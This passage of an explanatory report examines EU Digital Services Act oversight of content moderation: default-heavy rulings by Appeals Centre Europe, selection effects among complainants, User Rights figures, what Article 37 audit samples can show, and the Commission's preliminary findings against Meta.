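### Decisions by outside dispute bodies

A user who distrusts the platform's own answer can go to an outside body. One of the largest is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Pinterest and YouTube. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, 88% of them in the user's favour.

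Most of those rulings in users' favour were defaults. In 7,378 of the 10,285 cases (72%), the platform did not supply the content within 30 days, and the centre ruled for the user without seeing it. The centre examined the content in the other 2,907 cases. It disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of these (59%) and agreed in 1,193 (41%).

A default shows that the platform did not provide what the centre needed, but not whether its original decision was right. The platforms were wrong in 17% of all these cases if the original decision was right in every default, and in 88% if it was wrong in every default. The 59% error rate in the cases that platforms did supply is not a good estimate for all of them, because those cases clearly differ from the defaults.

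Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but examined the content in fewer than 150, and sided with the user in 35% of those. Meta supplied the content for fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 such disputes about Facebook and Instagram. The centre says platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find the content, send only the profile description, or claim that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21. Some of these failures may have real technical causes, but the user still gets no independent review of the suspension.

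Disputes about posts that a platform left up are easier to examine because the centre can open the link itself. It reviewed more than 2,100 of these disputes and disagreed with the platform in 63% of them, compared with 52% of the nearly 600 it reviewed about removed posts. This difference does not necessarily mean that platforms wrongly leave posts up more often than they wrongly remove them, because different people bring the two kinds of dispute.

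Three organisations that campaign against hate speech brought around half of the reviewed cases about posts left up. They know the rules and choose their examples carefully, and the centre agreed with them 68% of the time. The centre disagreed with platforms in 70% of the hate speech cases and 31% of the misinformation cases, so its overall rate of disagreement also depends heavily on which subjects people complain about. With equal numbers of each, the combined rate for the two subjects would have been about 50%, even with no change in how platforms moderate.

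The cases are also a tiny fraction of platforms' decisions. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 1.47 million complaints about removed posts that it did not restore. In a full year, the centre examined 341 removals from Facebook and reversed 187 of them (55%). If Facebook's next six months were similar, the centre examined one case for every 8,600 unsuccessful complaints. For each case to be examined, the user had to know that the centre existed, still care about the post and fill in a form, and Meta had to supply the content.

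Other bodies report different rates. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares reports from five of them. User Rights, a Berlin body where Eder and Russo work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those where it assessed the substance. In cases where the platform was supposed to supply the restricted content, User Rights had to decide 66% on the basis of missing information, and the complainant won almost all of these.

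Users choose which body to approach, and platforms pay the fees, so a body could attract more business by ruling for complainants. This incentive is a reason for caution about any one body's results, but it does not explain the missing content, which only the platforms can provide. Despite this incentive, Appeals Centre Europe sided with platforms in four of every ten cases it could examine.

Platforms often don't carry out decisions that favour the user. User Rights found that complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the disputes from the three campaign organisations and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Among the successes it reports is the case of a Czech photographer whose artistic nude Facebook had removed, even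 though the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. Facebook restored the picture about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute.

The problem of missing evidence has continued beyond the centre's first months. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that about two thirds of the reversals in the centre's first transparency report were defaults. The share rose to four fifths in the second report, partly because the centre had begun to accept disputes about accounts. Even so, the centre's head, Thomas Hughes, stopped short of calling the platforms systematically noncompliant, according to Courthouse News.

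### What a yearly audit can establish

Article 37 gives auditors access to a platform's data and premises, so they could avoid the problem of self-selected complaints by drawing a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed. The largest platforms cannot avoid the audit requirement by describing their software differently, as employers can with New York's hiring audits.

The auditor gives a positive, positive with comments or negative opinion on each duty, and must explain anything it could not examine. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or why it will not. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* provides the audit reports for Facebook and Instagram and the company's responses.

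The value of a positive opinion on complaint handling depends on what the auditor tested. Written procedures can be suitable even if staff don't follow them, so the auditor also needs to check completed complaints. If an auditor samples 60 complaints and finds that a qualified employee supervised every one, the auditor can be fairly confident that the platform usually follows its supervision rule. Were 5% of all complaints unsupervised, a sample of 60 would include none of them only about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). However, this test doesn't establish whether any of the 60 decisions were correct.

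To measure accuracy, the auditor would need experts to judge the complaints again and, as with moderators' accuracy scores, a much larger sample. If the experts disagreed with 9 of the 60 decisions, the estimated error rate would be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26%. With 60 complaints in each of the 24 official languages, the experts would have to judge 1,440 complaints, and the estimate for each language would still be this imprecise. An auditor who must also check compliance with dozens of other legal duties has little reason to do this much work unless regulators ask for it.

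The accounting firm KPMG (2026) compared audit reports for search engines, social media, marketplaces and other platforms. It concluded that results are steadily improving but that content moderation and transparency reporting remain difficult. The improvement means that auditors found platforms meeting more of their duties, which does not show that moderators or software are making fewer mistakes. For example, a platform could make excellent decisions and still fail the reporting duty because it published its accuracy by country instead of by language.

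Auditors could make their work much more useful by publishing how they chose their samples, how many decisions they repeated and how often they disagreed. The platform pays the auditor, so these details would also help outsiders judge how demanding the audit was.

### The Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. On 24 October 2025, it announced preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, as EUbusiness' *Brussels says TikTok and Meta in breach of EU's internet transparency rules* (2025) reported. The findings against both companies concerned researchers' access to public data. For Meta alone, the Commission also preliminarily found that users lacked adequate ways to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached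 DSA*.

The Commission objected that the appeals on Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain why they disagreed or attach evidence. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had changed its reporting and appeals tools since the DSA came into force. A preliminary finding does not establish a breach, and the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. That decision can include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

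If the Commission is right, the defect weakens the human review that Article 20 is meant to guarantee. Someone who quotes a slur to condemn it may need to point out context that the first moderator missed. Without that explanation, the person handling the appeal sees the same post, perhaps with the same word highlighted, and has little reason to decide differently. Having nothing new to read would help explain the median of 0.9 hours for a complaint.

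Cases at the outside bodies suggest that a complainant's explanation can lead a platform to change its decision. According to Eder and colleagues, the platform can see the explanation at the start of a case and correct its decision before the body rules. At User Rights, platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, though they may have had other reasons, such as avoiding further work on a minor dispute. One platform corrected its decision in more than half of its cases at this stage, and another in about 2%.
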